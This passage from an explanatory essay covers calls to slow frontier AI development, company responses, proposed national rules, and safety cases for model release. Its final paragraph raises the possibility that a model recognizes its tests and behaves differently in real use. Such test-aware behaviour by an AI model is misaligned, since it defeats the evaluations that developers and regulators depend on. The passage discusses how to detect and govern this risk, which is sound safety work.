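In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to accept them as well, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide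 slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Zuckerberg's example and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra both show that a company can sometimes wait without an agreement among competitors. But in both cases the company had a specific concern about one model. If a model has passed its tests, it is much harder for a company to hold it back just because nobody understands how it works, and an agreement would make the most difference in that case.

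OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules that month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and it has proposed requiring safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The developer has to explain what could go wrong and why the evidence rules it out, so a reviewer can look for weak steps in the argument.

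In an argument for releasing a frontier model, the weak step would often be the claim that the model will behave in real use as it did in tests. Interpretability researchers could help support that claim by looking for signs that the model had recognized the tests. If Nanda is right that no current approach is highly reliable, no developer could meet a requirement for certainty. A regulator could still accept a narrower argument, such as one for letting a model review code in an isolated system but not operate a company's network by itself.
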